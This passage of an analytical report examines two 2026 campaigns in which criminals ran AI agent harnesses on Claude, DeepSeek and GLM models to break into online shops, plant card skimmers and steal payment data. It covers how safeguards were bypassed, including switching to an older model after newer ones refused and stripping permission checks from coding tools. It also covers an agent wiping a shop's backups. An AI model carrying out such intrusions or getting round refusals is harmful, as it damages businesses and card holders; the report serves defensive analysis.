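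There seems to be no evidence that Kimi was used in the 100-company campaign. Neither Satter nor Fadda mentions it, and the hacker Unit 42 described was running a different campaign.

### The models in the card-theft campaign

The server that Gambit Security recovered provides much better evidence for the card-theft campaign. It held the agents' logs and a record of spending on OpenRouter, which shows only a total. The logs are more useful for identifying the models because the software wrote them as it worked.

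Sela identified the models that each of the three harnesses used. The thief directed the campaign through Hermes, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The thief had turned to this older model after newer ones refused. Strix searched for weaknesses using GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and later DeepSeek V4 Pro. Cairn carried out break-ins with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

A Claude model took part in this campaign and handled the work the thief was most closely involved in. Sela warns that his interim report may contain a few errors because the campaign was large and the data incomplete. Constantin (2026), in *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan*, notes that the news site The Next Web had not independently verified Gambit's findings. Still, an error about the model seems less likely than one about a particular victim, because the same few models would appear repeatedly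 in the logs.

Cairn's use of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the card thefts also makes the worker name in the other campaign more believable, because it shows that the combination can break into online shops. It is only weak evidence that the two operators are connected, because anyone can get both the harness and the model.

| Campaign | Model | Source | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-company campaign | DeepSeek, probably including V4.1 Flash | Satter; worker names in Fadda | Moderate |
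| 100-company campaign | Any Claude model | Satter mentions Claude Code, which can run without Claude | Weak |
| 100-company campaign | Kimi | None found | None |
| Card-theft campaign | Claude Opus 4.6, in Hermes | Sela, from the recovered server | Strong |
| Card-theft campaign | GLM 5.2, then DeepSeek V4 Pro, in Strix | Sela, from the recovered server | Strong |
| Card-theft campaign | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in Cairn | Sela, from the recovered server | Strong |

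### What Anthropic can do about misuse

A company that runs its own model has the most ways to stop misuse. It can close accounts, look for suspicious activity and train the model to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign after it noticed suspicious activity.

Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) describes an earlier case discovered by Gambit, in which the first warning seems to have come from outside Anthropic. Claude refused some of the hacker's requests, but the hacker eventually got past its safeguards. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts. A representative said the company feeds examples of misuse back into Claude, and that Opus 4.6, then one of its latest models, included probes that could disrupt misuse. Probes are detectors that look for warning signs in a model's internal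 activity while it works.

The card thief used the same model, Opus 4.6, some months later, so the probes evidently did not stop everything. The newer models' refusals suggest that Anthropic's safeguards had improved by then, but this was of limited value while the older model was still on sale. Anthropic could withdraw old models sooner, but that would inconvenience the many lawful customers who have built products on them and need time to test a replacement.

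Closing an account may stop a hacker only briefly. Okta, which makes login software, describes a trade in unauthorised access to AI models. Some sellers connect their customers to several model companies, so the service keeps working when one company shuts an account. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would ask some new customers for a government identity document and a live selfie. This makes it harder to open a replacement account, but it doesn't prevent criminals from stealing existing customers' accounts.

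Anthropic has far less control over someone who uses Claude Code with another company's model. It can't inspect the conversation, and Claude can't refuse requests it doesn't receive. Claude Code has its own safety settings, but they are on the user's computer, and the hacker Unit 42 described had removed the permission checks from all four coding tools. Unit 42 points out that removing them doesn't affect controls on a model company's servers, but those controls help only with requests sent to those servers.

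Anthropic could try to make Claude Code work only with Claude. An attacker could then keep using an old copy or switch to Pi, which at least one operator appears to have been using already, judging by the worker names. The restriction would mostly affect developers with good reasons to use another model.

### What OpenRouter and DeepSeek can do

OpenRouter can cut a customer off from every model it offers by closing their account. This could have been especially effective against the card thief, who reached all four models through OpenRouter, as Constantin reports. Anthropic and DeepSeek could each have seen only the requests to their own models. Only OpenRouter handled requests to all four, so it probably had the best chance of noticing the pattern.

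The pattern may not have been easy to notice, because OpenRouter would have had the same trouble as Fagerland telling criminals from lawful testers. A customer who loses an account can also open another or go to a competitor.

DeepSeek makes its models and also runs them for customers. According to OpenRouter's listing, DeepSeek supplies the October version of V4.1 Flash, so OpenRouter passes requests for that version to DeepSeek's servers. DeepSeek could refuse those requests or block their source, much as Anthropic can with Claude.

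But DeepSeek cannot take back a model whose files it has published. *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026), by the AI company Noeri, reports on versions of V4.1 Flash that the company specialised for tasks in fields such as law and finance. This is an ordinary use of an open-weight model, but a criminal could also run a copy privately or rent one from a host that doesn't vet its customers.

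Running a copy privately would take more effort, however, because the Chinese-speaking operator probably had around fifty projects going at once, and serving that many agents takes powerful computers. With a rented model, the operator paid only for tokens. Closing the rented accounts would therefore probably make such a campaign slower and more expensive, even though the operator could eventually find another source.

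Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenRouter do not appear to have said publicly whether they found or closed any of this operator's accounts. Their silence is weak evidence either way, because companies often close accounts without announcing it, and Anthropic may have had no account to close if the operator used only its harness and not its models. Moonshot has no known connection with the campaign.

### Similar users in Anthropic's report

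Anthropic's report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so it ends before the 100-company campaign began. But some of the users it describes worked in similar ways.

A Chinese-speaking espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007 targeted about fifty organisations, including retailers, schools and government agencies. A lead AI agent divided the work among many others, which ran in parallel. Anthropic concluded that the operators probably lived in Changsha, in southern China, and identified two of them as undergraduates at a university in the same province. One of the two was applying for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the group.

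A model company can study its customers' accounts and conversations over several months, which gives it information about an operator that Fagerland could not get from the panels. If attackers move to open-weight models on their own machines, investigators will lose the company's records, and that may matter as much as the company losing the power to ban attackers.

A Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, used a free penetration testing platform with worker agents, much as the Chinese-speaking operator used Cairn. The criminal broke into an AI supplier's test system, stole its keys to several companies' models, and used them to continue the attacks. A follow-on campaign targeted roughly thirty AI companies over about four days. The criminal wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but never got it.

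Other attackers have used stolen keys. People whom Anthropic suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used one victim's key for about three weeks. A French-speaking political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The owner of a stolen key pays for the tokens, and the activity appears under the owner's name, so a genuine bill from a model company can show the right model but the wrong user. There is no evidence that the Chinese-speaking operator used stolen keys, but the worker names would look the same either way.

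All the malicious hacking Anthropic found involved its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and none involved Fable or Mythos. The company credits the safeguards on Fable and Mythos, and the card thief's trouble with newer models is consistent with that. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its safeguards work, and it can report only the misuse it has detected.

The report also does not reliably show how many hackers use Claude Code, because a hacker who runs Claude Code only with DeepSeek, as the Chinese-speaking operator may have done, has no conversations with Claude for Anthropic to find.

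## What each break-in cost

Fagerland estimated that the agents used about $5,000 worth of tokens in the whole campaign, or about $50 for each of the roughly 100 companies breached. The estimate covers only tokens, and he had no bill to check it against. About 8% of the 1,200 attempts succeeded, so the $50 includes about eleven failed attempts for each successful one, at a little over $4 per attempt.

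### How NorForge reached $50

NorForge seems to have started with the cost of a single project. Radar Digital reports an average of about $5, including projects that failed or stopped early, and a success rate of about 10%. At that rate, one break-in takes about ten projects, which cost $50. At $5 each, 1,100 projects cost $5,500, and rounding could explain the difference from $5,000. The $50 and $5,000 figures are therefore probably the same estimate expressed in two ways, so neither confirms the other.

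The $5 is the weak point. NorForge could not see how many tokens the agents had used, and it acknowledged considerable uncertainty.

The researchers could see how long projects ran and what the agents posted on the boards, but the posts are a poor guide to token use. An agent may read dozens of web pages and post one line about them. The model also rereads the conversation so far at every step, and the operator pays for that reading each time. Pensar's *you will be outspent on tokens*, a security vendor's blog post, estimates that the model reads 85 to 90% of an agent's tokens and writes the rest.

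### If the total or the count is wrong

The number of breaches is probably more reliable than the total cost, because NorForge checked some of the break-ins and several companies confirmed theirs. The table shows the cost per breach for a range of possible values.

| Total token cost | 50 breaches | 100 breaches | 150 breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | $50 | $25 | $17 |
| $5,000 | $100 | $50 | $33 |
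| $10,000 | $200 | $100 | $67 |
| $20,000 | $400 | $200 | $133 |

Some breaches, like that of SharkNinja's support site, are also worth little to someone who wants payment data. If only one in four breaches gave the operator something to sell, each useful breach would have cost $200, even if both of Fagerland's figures are correct.

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* defines the expected cost per success as the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It proposes reporting this figure alongside the success rate when testing AI models, because a model with a low success rate can seem incapable of a task that it can complete affordably through repeated attempts. This matters most for attackers who, like the Chinese-speaking operator, have many possible targets, lose nothing by failing and need only an occasional success. A human tester who failed at eleven out of twelve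 companies would soon have no clients, but the operator could afford that failure rate at $4 an attempt.

### The card thief's spending

The figures for the card-theft campaign are better, because Gambit Security found a record of the thief's OpenRouter balance. Sela reports that the thief spent $7,005.71 in the four weeks to 25 August, or about $250 a day. The agents then worked for three more weeks and called the models about twice as often.

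If the daily spending also doubled, those three weeks cost about $10,500 and the whole campaign about $17,500. If the thief moved to cheaper models and the daily spending stayed the same, the total was about $12,300. Sela may have reasoned similarly, since his likely total is $12,000 to $18,000.

The hacker also kept a cost review, which lists 101 completed scans at a mean of $25.46 each, ranging from $3.13 to $79.31. Costs varied widely because an agent may finish a simple site quickly but spend hours on a complicated one. The 101 scans cost about $2,570 in total, at most around a fifth of the campaign's likely total. The rest presumably went on unfinished scans, the break-ins themselves and the agent that directed the campaign.

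### Why $25 and $50 are not comparable

The card thief's $25 is the price of a completed scan, which only looks for weaknesses and may find none. If it finds one, the thief still has to pay for agents to exploit it. The Chinese-speaking operator's $50 is the price of each successful break-in, including the money spent on failed attempts. Constantin's headline, which has "$25 a scan", is therefore more accurate than Sela's "$25 a Company", which makes the thief look twice as efficient as the operator.

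According to Sela, the thief started 105 attack projects between 10 and 15 September and breached at least 27 companies to varying degrees. At $250 to $500 a day, those six days cost $1,500 to $3,000, or about $56 to $111 per breached company. This rough estimate leaves out the August scans that had found some of the weaknesses, so the true cost was probably somewhat higher.

Assuming one project per company, about a quarter of those projects led to a breach, three times the rate in the 100-company campaign. The earlier scans are a likely reason, because an agent that starts with a report of a known weakness has a much easier task than one that starts with a web address. The thief also gave the agents more help, and some of the companies breached "to varying degrees" may have had only minor breaches.

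The comparison also suggests that Fagerland's figure of $5 per project may be too low. The thief's scanner ran 146 times in late August for a total of 633 hours, or a little over four hours a run. If each run cost about $25, the thief was paying around $6 an hour. The Chinese-speaking operator's successful projects took about 23 hours each, so $5 per project would be 22 cents an hour. A cheaper model and time spent waiting for a free agent could explain much of the difference, but perhaps not all of it.

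The thief's September spending works out to $14 to $29 per attack project. At that rate, 1,200 attempts would have cost $17,000 to $34,000, or $170 to $340 per breach. The real cost of the 100-company campaign is probably lower, since the thief also used more expensive models, but $50 looks closer to the bottom of the plausible range than the top.

### What both figures leave out

Tokens are only part of what such a campaign costs. At an assumed $20 a month each, machines for the 14 control panels would add only $280 a month. The operator also had to buy, steal or put together the list of shops with traffic figures.

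The operator's time may cost more than the machines. The card thief typed 1,951 prompts in 260 sessions. Assuming two minutes per prompt and $30 an hour, that is 65 hours of work, which adds nearly $2,000 to the cost. The Chinese-speaking operator probably spent much less time on each target, having apparently automated most of the tasks.

Making money from the access would add to the cost, because the operator would have to keep a card skimmer hidden and give the marketplace a share of the sales.

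The risk of arrest is the hardest cost to estimate. If an operator had a 2% chance of going to prison for five years and would otherwise earn $30,000 a year, the expected loss would be $3,000 in income alone, or $30 for each of 100 breaches. An operator in a country that rarely prosecutes attacks on foreign companies might put the risk close to zero.

### Why small shops are worth attacking

A human hacker has to ignore most small shops because a day's work on one costs more than the hacker is likely to make from it. An example with assumed values shows how much agents change this.

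Suppose a thief sells each stolen card record for $5 and keeps half after paying the marketplace and any helpers. Suppose also that a skimmer works in one of every three breached shops and runs for a month before someone removes it. Each order a breached shop receives in a month is then worth about 83 cents to the thief on average. In the table, only the agents' token cost and success rate come from the campaign, and the other values are assumptions.

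| | AI agents | Skilled person |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | About $4 | $300 (10 hours at $30) |
| Successful attempts | 1 in 12 | 1 in 4 |
| Cost of attempts per breach | About $50 | $1,200 |
| Other costs per breach | $50 | $50 |
| Monthly orders needed to break even | 120 | 1,500 |

A shop with 300 orders a month would bring in $250, so the thief with agents would make $150 and the skilled person would lose $1,000. If Fagerland's estimate were ten times too low and each breach cost $500 in tokens, the thief with agents would break even on a shop with 660 monthly orders, still less than half of what the skilled person needs.

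The Chinese-speaking operator's targets were larger than this, typically with traffic of at least 200,000. If that means monthly visits, and one visit in a hundred ends in a purchase, a shop with 200,000 visits had 2,000 orders a month. By the same assumptions, a skilled person could also have made a profit attacking these shops, but at ten hours each, 1,200 shops would take about six years of full-time work. The agents tried them all in three weeks. For shops of this size, the main change is that a single criminal can attack many more of them. Agents also make it worthwhile to attack much smaller shops that would not have justified a person's time.

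Colliander similarly argues that this campaign differed from earlier cases in its economics rather than in any new kind of weakness. But nobody has shown that the campaign made money. Thieves may also have trouble selling so many cards. If more of them use agents, the price of a record will probably fall until the smallest shops are no longer worth the effort.

Income from such campaigns is also very uneven. The card thief took at least 600,000 unexpired card records from just two companies. Even if each record was worth only ten cents, the total would be $60,000, more than three times the highest estimate of the thief's token costs. An operator who hopes for one or two finds like that can afford to lose money on nearly every other target.

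### When it pays to give up

An operator also has to decide how long the agents should keep trying at each site. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that each doubling of the tokens used per attempt raises the success rate on its hacking tests by about the same number of percentage points.

Suppose a $4 attempt has an 8% chance of getting in, and each doubling of the spending adds four percentage points. An $8 attempt succeeds 12% of the time and a $16 attempt 16% of the time, so the average cost per breach rises from $50 to $67 and then to $100. An operator with plenty of untried shops therefore gets more breaches for the same money by giving up early on each one, while someone targeting one particular company has reason to keep paying.

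The Chinese-speaking operator doesn't seem to have followed this rule strictly. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ-агенты атаковали 1200 сайтов в четырёх странах и взломали более 100 компаний*, a Russian account of the case, that some tasks ran for more than five days. Tokens may have been so cheap that a time limit wasn't worth setting. AISI's tests also differ from attacks on online shops, and agents that can't find a weakness in a shop won't break in at any budget.

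### The cost of harder targets

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compares security agents at fixed cost levels. This is closer to the choice a criminal faces than the tests researchers often run, which give hacking agents generous budgets to see the most they can do.

Other figures from 2026 show that costs rise quickly with difficulty. *Failure got cheap*, a post by the blogger lucavauda, describes a search that made 1,000 attempts, at under $20 each, and found a flaw that human reviewers and automated tools had missed for 27 years. The post also says that writing working attack code for a known flaw in Linux, the operating system that most web servers use, cost under $2,000 and took about a day.

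Taking over a whole company network costs even more. According to Pensar, Anthropic's Mythos Preview did this in three of ten attempts on a test network, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. Based on Pensar's estimate of the share of tokens read, an attempt using all 100 million would cost $3,500 to $4,000, and each successful takeover would cost about $12,000 to $13,000, including failed attempts. Actual costs could be lower, because some attempts may have used fewer tokens and model companies often discount text the model has already read.

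Fifty dollars is therefore the price of breaking into a fairly weak website with a cheap model. It is a poor guide to what breaking into a bank would cost.

### The price of a professional test

A traditional penetration test costs $10,000 to $30,000, according to Trailhead Security's *Autonomous Penetration Testing*. Trailhead sells a cheaper automated service, so it has a reason to make traditional tests look expensive. (Its product is also called Cairn, but it is not the harness used in this campaign.) Even at $10,000, one test costs twice Fagerland's estimate for the attacks on all 1,200 sites.

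However, the two prices are for different work. A tester should look for every serious weakness, avoid damaging the site and explain how to fix any problems found. An attacker needs only one way in and can abandon a failed attempt without documenting it. Most of the operator's $4 attempts produced nothing a shop owner could use.

Automated testing is the fairer comparison, and there the low prices help shop owners too. An owner has to test only one shop and doesn't pay for failures at eleven others. Trailhead Security's subscriptions start at $299 a month, or about $3,600 a year, while a weekly scan at the card thief's average price would cost about $1,300 a year in tokens. For a small shop, the larger expense is probably paying a developer to read the results and fix the site.

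## Which companies were breached and what was taken

Reuters named three of the more than 100 companies whose websites the agents broke into: Deere, SharkNinja and Cummins. None of the three reported a loss of customer data, and Reuters could not establish how much data, if any, the agents had copied from any of the companies.

### The companies that replied

Deere told Satter that it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had "no indication that sensitive information was accessed". This confirmed an incident, but Deere did not say which website the agents got into or how long they had access. "Accessed" covers more than "stolen", because an intruder can read a file without copying it. "Sensitive" is vaguer, since some companies use it only for things like passwords and card numbers, not for a list of customers' names and email addresses.

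SharkNinja gave the most specific reply. It said that it had contained the threat and that the intruder had reached a standalone site with only product support information. If so, the site probably held little worth stealing, since companies usually publish their manuals and troubleshooting pages.

SharkNinja's support site is an odd target for this operator, who typically assigned the agents shops that would accept an order. The agents may have started at one of SharkNinja's shops and found the support site while looking for another way in. They did something similar at the big company, which Satter doesn't name, where they found no weakness in the main application.

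Cummins said it was investigating a report of a "potential cyber-attack" on a website that one of its suppliers operates. It neither confirmed nor denied a breach, so the evidence is weaker than for the other two companies. Cummins may not have been able to say more then, because the supplier would normally have the server and its logs.

Two smaller businesses, which Satter doesn't name, also acknowledged a breach. With Deere and SharkNinja, that makes four confirmed victims, or about 4% of the total. Colliander puts the three large companies' statements under the heading "Bolagen tonar ned" ("The companies play it down"). The companies had reason to play down a breach, but their statements would be much the same if the breaches really were minor.

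The other companies in the Cairn records did not answer Reuters. A week later, Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) named the same three large companies. Online shoppers in the four target countries therefore can't tell from these accounts whether a particular small shop was in the records. Their best option is to check their card statements for payments they don't recognise.

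### The wider list of targets

Snorre Fagerland says the targets varied widely but were mostly in the United States, Japan and Australia, and that the hacker was mainly interested in online shopping and payment systems. The three named victims are all manufacturers, but they are probably not typical of the list, since Reuters had good reason to name companies its readers would recognise.

If the operator's traffic range of 200,000 to 1.5 million means monthly visits, the shops had roughly 6,600 to 50,000 visits a day. That would exclude both hobby shops and the largest retailers, which have big security teams. The operator seems to have wanted shops with plenty of customers but modest defences.

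This range describes the sites the operator chose, which may differ from the sites the agents broke into. A large manufacturer's main website probably gets more than 1.5 million visits a month, so the agents may have reached such companies through smaller sites, or the operator may also have used other lists.

### Attempts, access and theft

"Breached" can mean anything from a few minutes of access to a support site to the theft of every customer's card number. The table separates four levels of harm and shows which ones the evidence supports in the 100-company campaign.

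| Level | What the intruder has done | Extent | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Looked for a way in | More than 1,200 sites | The operator's tasks in Cairn |
| Access | Got into a system | More than 100 companies | The agents' reports; four companies' replies |
| Lasting access | Left a way back in, such as a web shell | Unknown | The agents' reports; NorForge's checks of some sites |
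| Stolen data | Copied information out of the system | Unknown | No company has confirmed a theft to Reuters |

It is harder to count the companies where the operator kept lasting access than the companies the agents got into. EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026) describes instructions to find exploitable access to shopping sites. An agent could do that by proving that a way in existed, without leaving anything behind. Some of the more than 100 companies may therefore have a flaw to fix but no web shell on their servers.

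EconoTimes reports that in one of NorForge's direct checks, the researchers reached a web shell on the website of a company that sells hardware parts. The shell was an uploader, a small tool for putting more files on the server, so an intruder could use it later to install something else, such as a card skimmer. EconoTimes doesn't state which operator's agents put it there, and Fagerland's caption for the attack on a major American online retailer doesn't identify the operator either. Both cases show that Cairn's agents can get this far, but they are weaker evidence about the 100-company campaign.

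Agents had copied passwords and keys to the open panels, which is some evidence of theft if passwords count as data. Radar Digital's account covers all the suspicious panels, so it does not show how many of these passwords and keys came from the Chinese-speaking operator's victims. The safest course for any company on the list is to change every password and key that the affected server held.

Customers' main worry is their payment details, but the evidence concerns the operator's aim and does not show a theft. EconoTimes points out that NorForge inferred the plan to make money from the access later, and that the panels recorded no such instruction. It contrasts this with another Cairn operation, in which the English instructions were to steal cryptocurrency and card data. NorForge's assessment is still convincing, given the operator's choice of targets.

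If NorForge is right, the early discovery may have prevented much of the harm. A shop that removes the web shell before anyone installs a skimmer loses no card details to skimming. Reuters was contacting victims less than four weeks into the campaign. The operator could have started collecting card details at some shops by then, but may not have got that far while still adding targets.

Nobody has shown that the operator installed even one card skimmer. As a rough estimate, if all 100 breached sites were shops in the operator's traffic range, one visit in a hundred ended in a purchase, and skimmers ran for a month at a third of the shops, they would have collected between about 67,000 and 500,000 sets of card details. At that scale, a few weeks' delay in warning the shops could matter a great deal.

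### Why "no indication" is weaker than proof

Copying a customer list leaves the original in place, so the company has to look for traces of the copying, mainly in the server's logs. Many companies delete logs after a few weeks to save space, and some never record which files a visitor opened. An intruder who controls the server may also be able to edit or delete the logs.

Card skimmers are especially hard to detect from server logs. A skimmer usually runs in the customer's browser and sends the card details straight to the thief, so the shop's server may have no record of the transfer. A shop owner could check all the logs and truthfully report no indication of theft while the skimmer was still running.

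An inspection can also miss a web shell. Microsoft (2026) describes web shells that stay inactive while a site runs normally and respond only to requests that carry a particular cookie, a small piece of text sent by the visitor's browser. Shadowserver, which sends network owners lists of hacked websites, warns that a web shell may still be present even if its address returns "page not found" when checked from outside.

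Some intrusions stay hidden for years. Intezer's *XE Group* describes a criminal group, once known mainly for skimming cards, that exploited an unknown flaw in a product called VeraCore in 2020. Investigators discovered this only in 2024, after the group returned and reactivated a web shell it had planted years earlier. Until then, a company breached this way could honestly have said it had no indication of an intruder.

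Deere replied at most 24 days after the campaign began, which is early for a full investigation. Its statement still makes a serious theft from Deere less likely. Deere can examine its own servers, which neither Reuters nor NorForge can do, and a listed company that misleads the public about a breach risks investor lawsuits. The statement provides no information about the shops that never answered, which probably have fewer logs and fewer people to read them.

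### Why a supplier's site or a forgotten one can matter

SharkNinja and Cummins each said the incident involved a site separate from their main systems. That usually limits the harm, but how much depends on what the site connects to. An old support site may share a password with the main shop, or be able to look up orders in its customer database. MITRE's *Server Software Component* (2019), an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking methods, describes a web shell as a gateway from a web server into the network behind it. One of its examples is the hacking group Sandworm's use of a web shell in the 2022 attack on Ukraine's electricity supply.

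A separate site can be useful to a thief even if it isn't connected to the company's other systems, because customers trust a site with the company's name on it. For example, an intruder could add an offer of a $12 replacement part to a blender company's support site. A customer whose blender has stopped working might see the offer and type in a card number, and the intruder would get the card details without breaking into the company's real shop.

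One supplier may run websites for dozens of companies, so an intruder who gets into its server may reach all of them. Each company then has to wait for the supplier to find out what happened. According to Intezer, XE Group moved from skimming payment cards to stealing information through companies that supply manufacturers and distributors. The agents in the 100-company campaign may have reached the supplier's site by chance, but someone who bought the access could still use it to steal information this way.

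The best protection is to keep such a site separate, with its own passwords and no connection to customer data, and to switch it off when nobody needs it. If SharkNinja's support site was as isolated as the company says, its isolation probably explains why the breach was minor.

### Legal and official consequences

Colliander's article of 25 October, six days after Reuters' report, mentions no arrests, lawsuits or formal breach notices. It was too early to expect many, because NorForge was still trying to warn the victims, and a company that has just learned of a break-in needs time to find out whether the law requires it to tell anyone.

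A company's duty to report a breach often depends on what the intruder took. Under rules the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, a listed company must report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. A break-in at a support site or a supplier's web page would rarely be material to a company the size of Deere or Cummins, so such a company could be breached and never file a report.

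Australian law gives a company 30 days to assess a suspected data breach, and requires it to notify people only if the breach is likely to cause someone serious harm. A shop that first heard of the break-in on 19 October would have had until 18 November to assess it. The law has also generally exempted businesses with a yearly turnover of A$3 million or less, so some of the operator's smaller Australian targets may not have had to notify anyone. For example, a shop with 2,000 orders a month averaging A$100 has a yearly turnover of A$2.4 million.

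Customers who sue over a breach face a similar difficulty. They usually have to show that it harmed them, which is hard when the company doesn't know whether any data left its systems. An arrest would require identifying the operator, and neither Reuters nor NorForge has published a name or location.

Australian shop owners may come across an earlier official warning that looks related to the 100-company campaign but concerns different attacks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Large-scale exploitation campaign targeting website content management systems (CMS)* is a critical alert, which calls for immediate action, about attacks on the software that companies use to run their websites.

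If the operator did steal card details, banks may well notice before any court or regulator does. When many customers report fraud, a bank can check their earlier purchases for a shop in common. Stolen records may also turn up for sale. Either could reveal a theft that did not show in the shop's own logs, though possibly not until months after the break-in.

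## The earlier card-theft campaign and whether the same person ran it

Investigators found the stolen data from the card-theft campaign, but not from the 100-company campaign. Sela's team at Gambit Security recovered the thief's staging server, the machine where an intruder keeps tools and stolen files. It held payment card data, the agents' logs and the thief's instructions, which the team used to reconstruct the campaign.

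According to InternetUA's *Хакер за допомогою ШІ-агентів викрав дані понад 600 тисяч банківських карток* (2026), the thief had left the campaign's infrastructure exposed on the internet. This Ukrainian retelling isn't a very careful source, since it lists Kimi among the thief's models where Sela lists GLM. But an exposed server would explain how a private company came to read the thief's files.

The attacks went back to July 2026 and were still running when Gambit published its report on 22 September. The busiest period it describes is 10 to 15 September, with 105 attack projects and at least 27 breached companies. By the time Gambit examined the server, 57 of the projects had disappeared, leaving 48 to study. If all 27 breaches came from those 48 projects, more than half of the 48 succeeded. If the thief had mainly deleted failed projects, the success rate across all 105 would be closer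 to a quarter.

In the Reuters article that Claims Journal republished, Satter later put the number of breached companies at 25, without explaining the change. Gambit may have revised its count, or the number may be a mistake, perhaps taken from the $25 in the title of Gambit's report. The figure of at least 27 is better because it comes directly from the investigators. The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use Chinese AI models to steal over half million credit cards* attributes fewer than 100 attacks to a group of hackers, although Sela counts 105 projects and describes a single operator.

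### How the three harnesses shared the work

*ИИ-агенты взломали десятки магазинов и украли данные 600 тысяч карт* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of Gambit's findings, describes one batch of 301 possible target shops, in which the agent was to look only for serious weaknesses. The thief preferred shops that ran custom software. That makes sense, because thousands of companies may use a popular shop program and report its flaws, while perhaps only two or three developers have ever read a shop's custom code.

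Strix did the searching, with 146 runs in late August that covered 138 hosts (individual machines or addresses), so it must have scanned a few more than once. The scans added up to 633 hours but took 195 hours of elapsed time, so about three were running at any one time.

The thief used Hermes to decide what to do with the scan reports, often by asking the agent whether a report contained anything worth pursuing. Some of the reports then went to Cairn, which carried out the attack.

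Hermes also managed the steps after a break-in, such as choosing what to copy and which traces to remove. It keeps information from earlier sessions and can save instructions for later use, called skills, so the thief didn't have to explain the same methods again at each new shop. The thief's copy had 121 skills, 78 of them for attacks.

Antipov describes one attack in which an agent found a way to read a shop's database. The database held the one-time codes that protect staff logins, so the agent could sign in as an administrator. It then reached the company's internal systems, found the key to the stored card numbers and decrypted them. Nobody had planned this route. Sela found that the routes mostly differed between victims, which makes such attacks harder to recognise from descriptions of earlier ones.

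### How much supervision remained

The thief typed 1,951 prompts into Hermes in 260 sessions. If those sessions cover the whole period from the start of July to the middle of September, that is about 25 prompts a day. Sela says the thief used only a few prompts per target. At five each, 1,951 prompts would cover about 390 targets, which fits Sela's description of attacks on hundreds of retailers.

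Most of the prompts were short instructions in Chinese to start an attack, try a general next step or use access the agents had gained. In others, the thief checked whether planted code would attract attention or told the agent when to clean up. Judging by these prompts, the thief followed the work closely but did little of it by hand.

Sela describes the harnesses as running "almost entirely unattended". That fits Strix and Cairn, which worked for hours without help, but it fits Hermes less well. The card-theft campaign is therefore weaker evidence than the 100-company campaign that agents can complete an intrusion without human guidance. It may be better evidence of how criminals will work, since a few minutes of the thief's attention per shop may prevent hours of wasted effort.

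Human supervision may also have helped the agents work faster. Their successful break-ins usually took less than a day, and often only a few hours, compared with an average of about 23 hours in the 100-company campaign. But the thief's Cairn agents could also start from a Strix report, so it is hard to say how much of the difference was due to supervision.

### Who lost what

The thief took at least 600,000 records of unexpired cards from two companies. Antipov says American banks issued 488,372 of the cards, or 79%, which implies a total of about 618,000. Thousands more belonged to customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Britain, New Zealand and other countries.

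These records came from the two companies' own systems, so the total probably doesn't include cards that the skimmers copied at checkout. The number of skimmed cards is unknown and could still have been rising when Gambit published its report.

The number of skimmers is also uncertain. In his summary, Sela counts skimmers on five companies' websites. Constantin and Antipov, writing about the same investigation, report that Gambit confirmed skimmers at 19 of the named victims and found them on more than 100 other sites. The five may be the cases where Gambit could show that this thief's agents installed the skimmer, and the larger figures may include sites linked to the campaign in other ways, but none of the three accounts explains the gap. Five is the safer minimum, though the larger figures suggest that the true number is much higher.

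After an American wine retailer restored its site, a scheduled task put the skimmer back every two minutes, according to Constantin. Staff could have cleaned the checkout page, tested it and believed the problem was solved. Removing such a skimmer for good requires finding whatever keeps changing the page, or rebuilding the server from a copy made before the break-in.

The agents also gained "some level of access" to a Fortune 500 hospitality company, a major US airline, a large industrial supplies distributor and an online fashion retailer. This could mean access to anything from a minor website to a booking system, as with the large companies in the 100-company campaign.

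Gambit's researchers passed the stolen card details they found to organisations that alert the banks, so that banks can cancel the cards before anyone uses them. Nobody can do this for the 100-company campaign, because investigators have not published or described any comparable collection of stolen cards.

### The bicycle shop's deleted data

The agents also destroyed data. Hermes had instructions to delete the original payment details from a shop's database after copying them, perhaps to hide the theft or to stop other thieves from taking the same cards. At a bicycle shop, according to Antipov, an agent created temporary database tables to sort what it had taken. When it later deleted them, it selected tables by name too broadly and wiped 180, including backups that the shop's administrators had made.

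This kind of mistake is easy to make. Suppose an agent starts the names of its own tables with "copy", and the shop's staff already do the same for their backups. Deleting everything that begins with "copy" removes both. A person who looked at the list first would probably wonder why it had 180 names instead of five or six.

The thief had nothing to gain from the extra damage. A skimmer earns money only while the shop is taking orders, and a shop that suddenly loses its data will call in specialists, who may find the intruder. Most card thieves therefore have a selfish reason to be careful with a victim's systems. An agent told to clean up may not take this into account unless someone tells it to.

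Nobody seems to have meant to delete the bicycle shop's backups, and the thief may have had no copy to return. That makes the danger different from deliberate sabotage or extortion. Extortionists often lock a company's files and sell it the key, so the company has at least a chance of getting the files back.

Agents following one faulty instruction could also damage several shops in a night, before the thief learns about the first. Sela says deletion or clean-up by the agents disrupted companies in some of the breaches, so the bicycle shop may not have been the only one. The thief may not have written the instruction, because Hermes can write and edit its own skills.

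A shop can limit the damage by keeping a backup where its web server has no permission to change it. Backups in the same database are convenient for undoing small errors, but anyone who controls the database, including a careless agent, can delete them too.

### How good Gambit's evidence is

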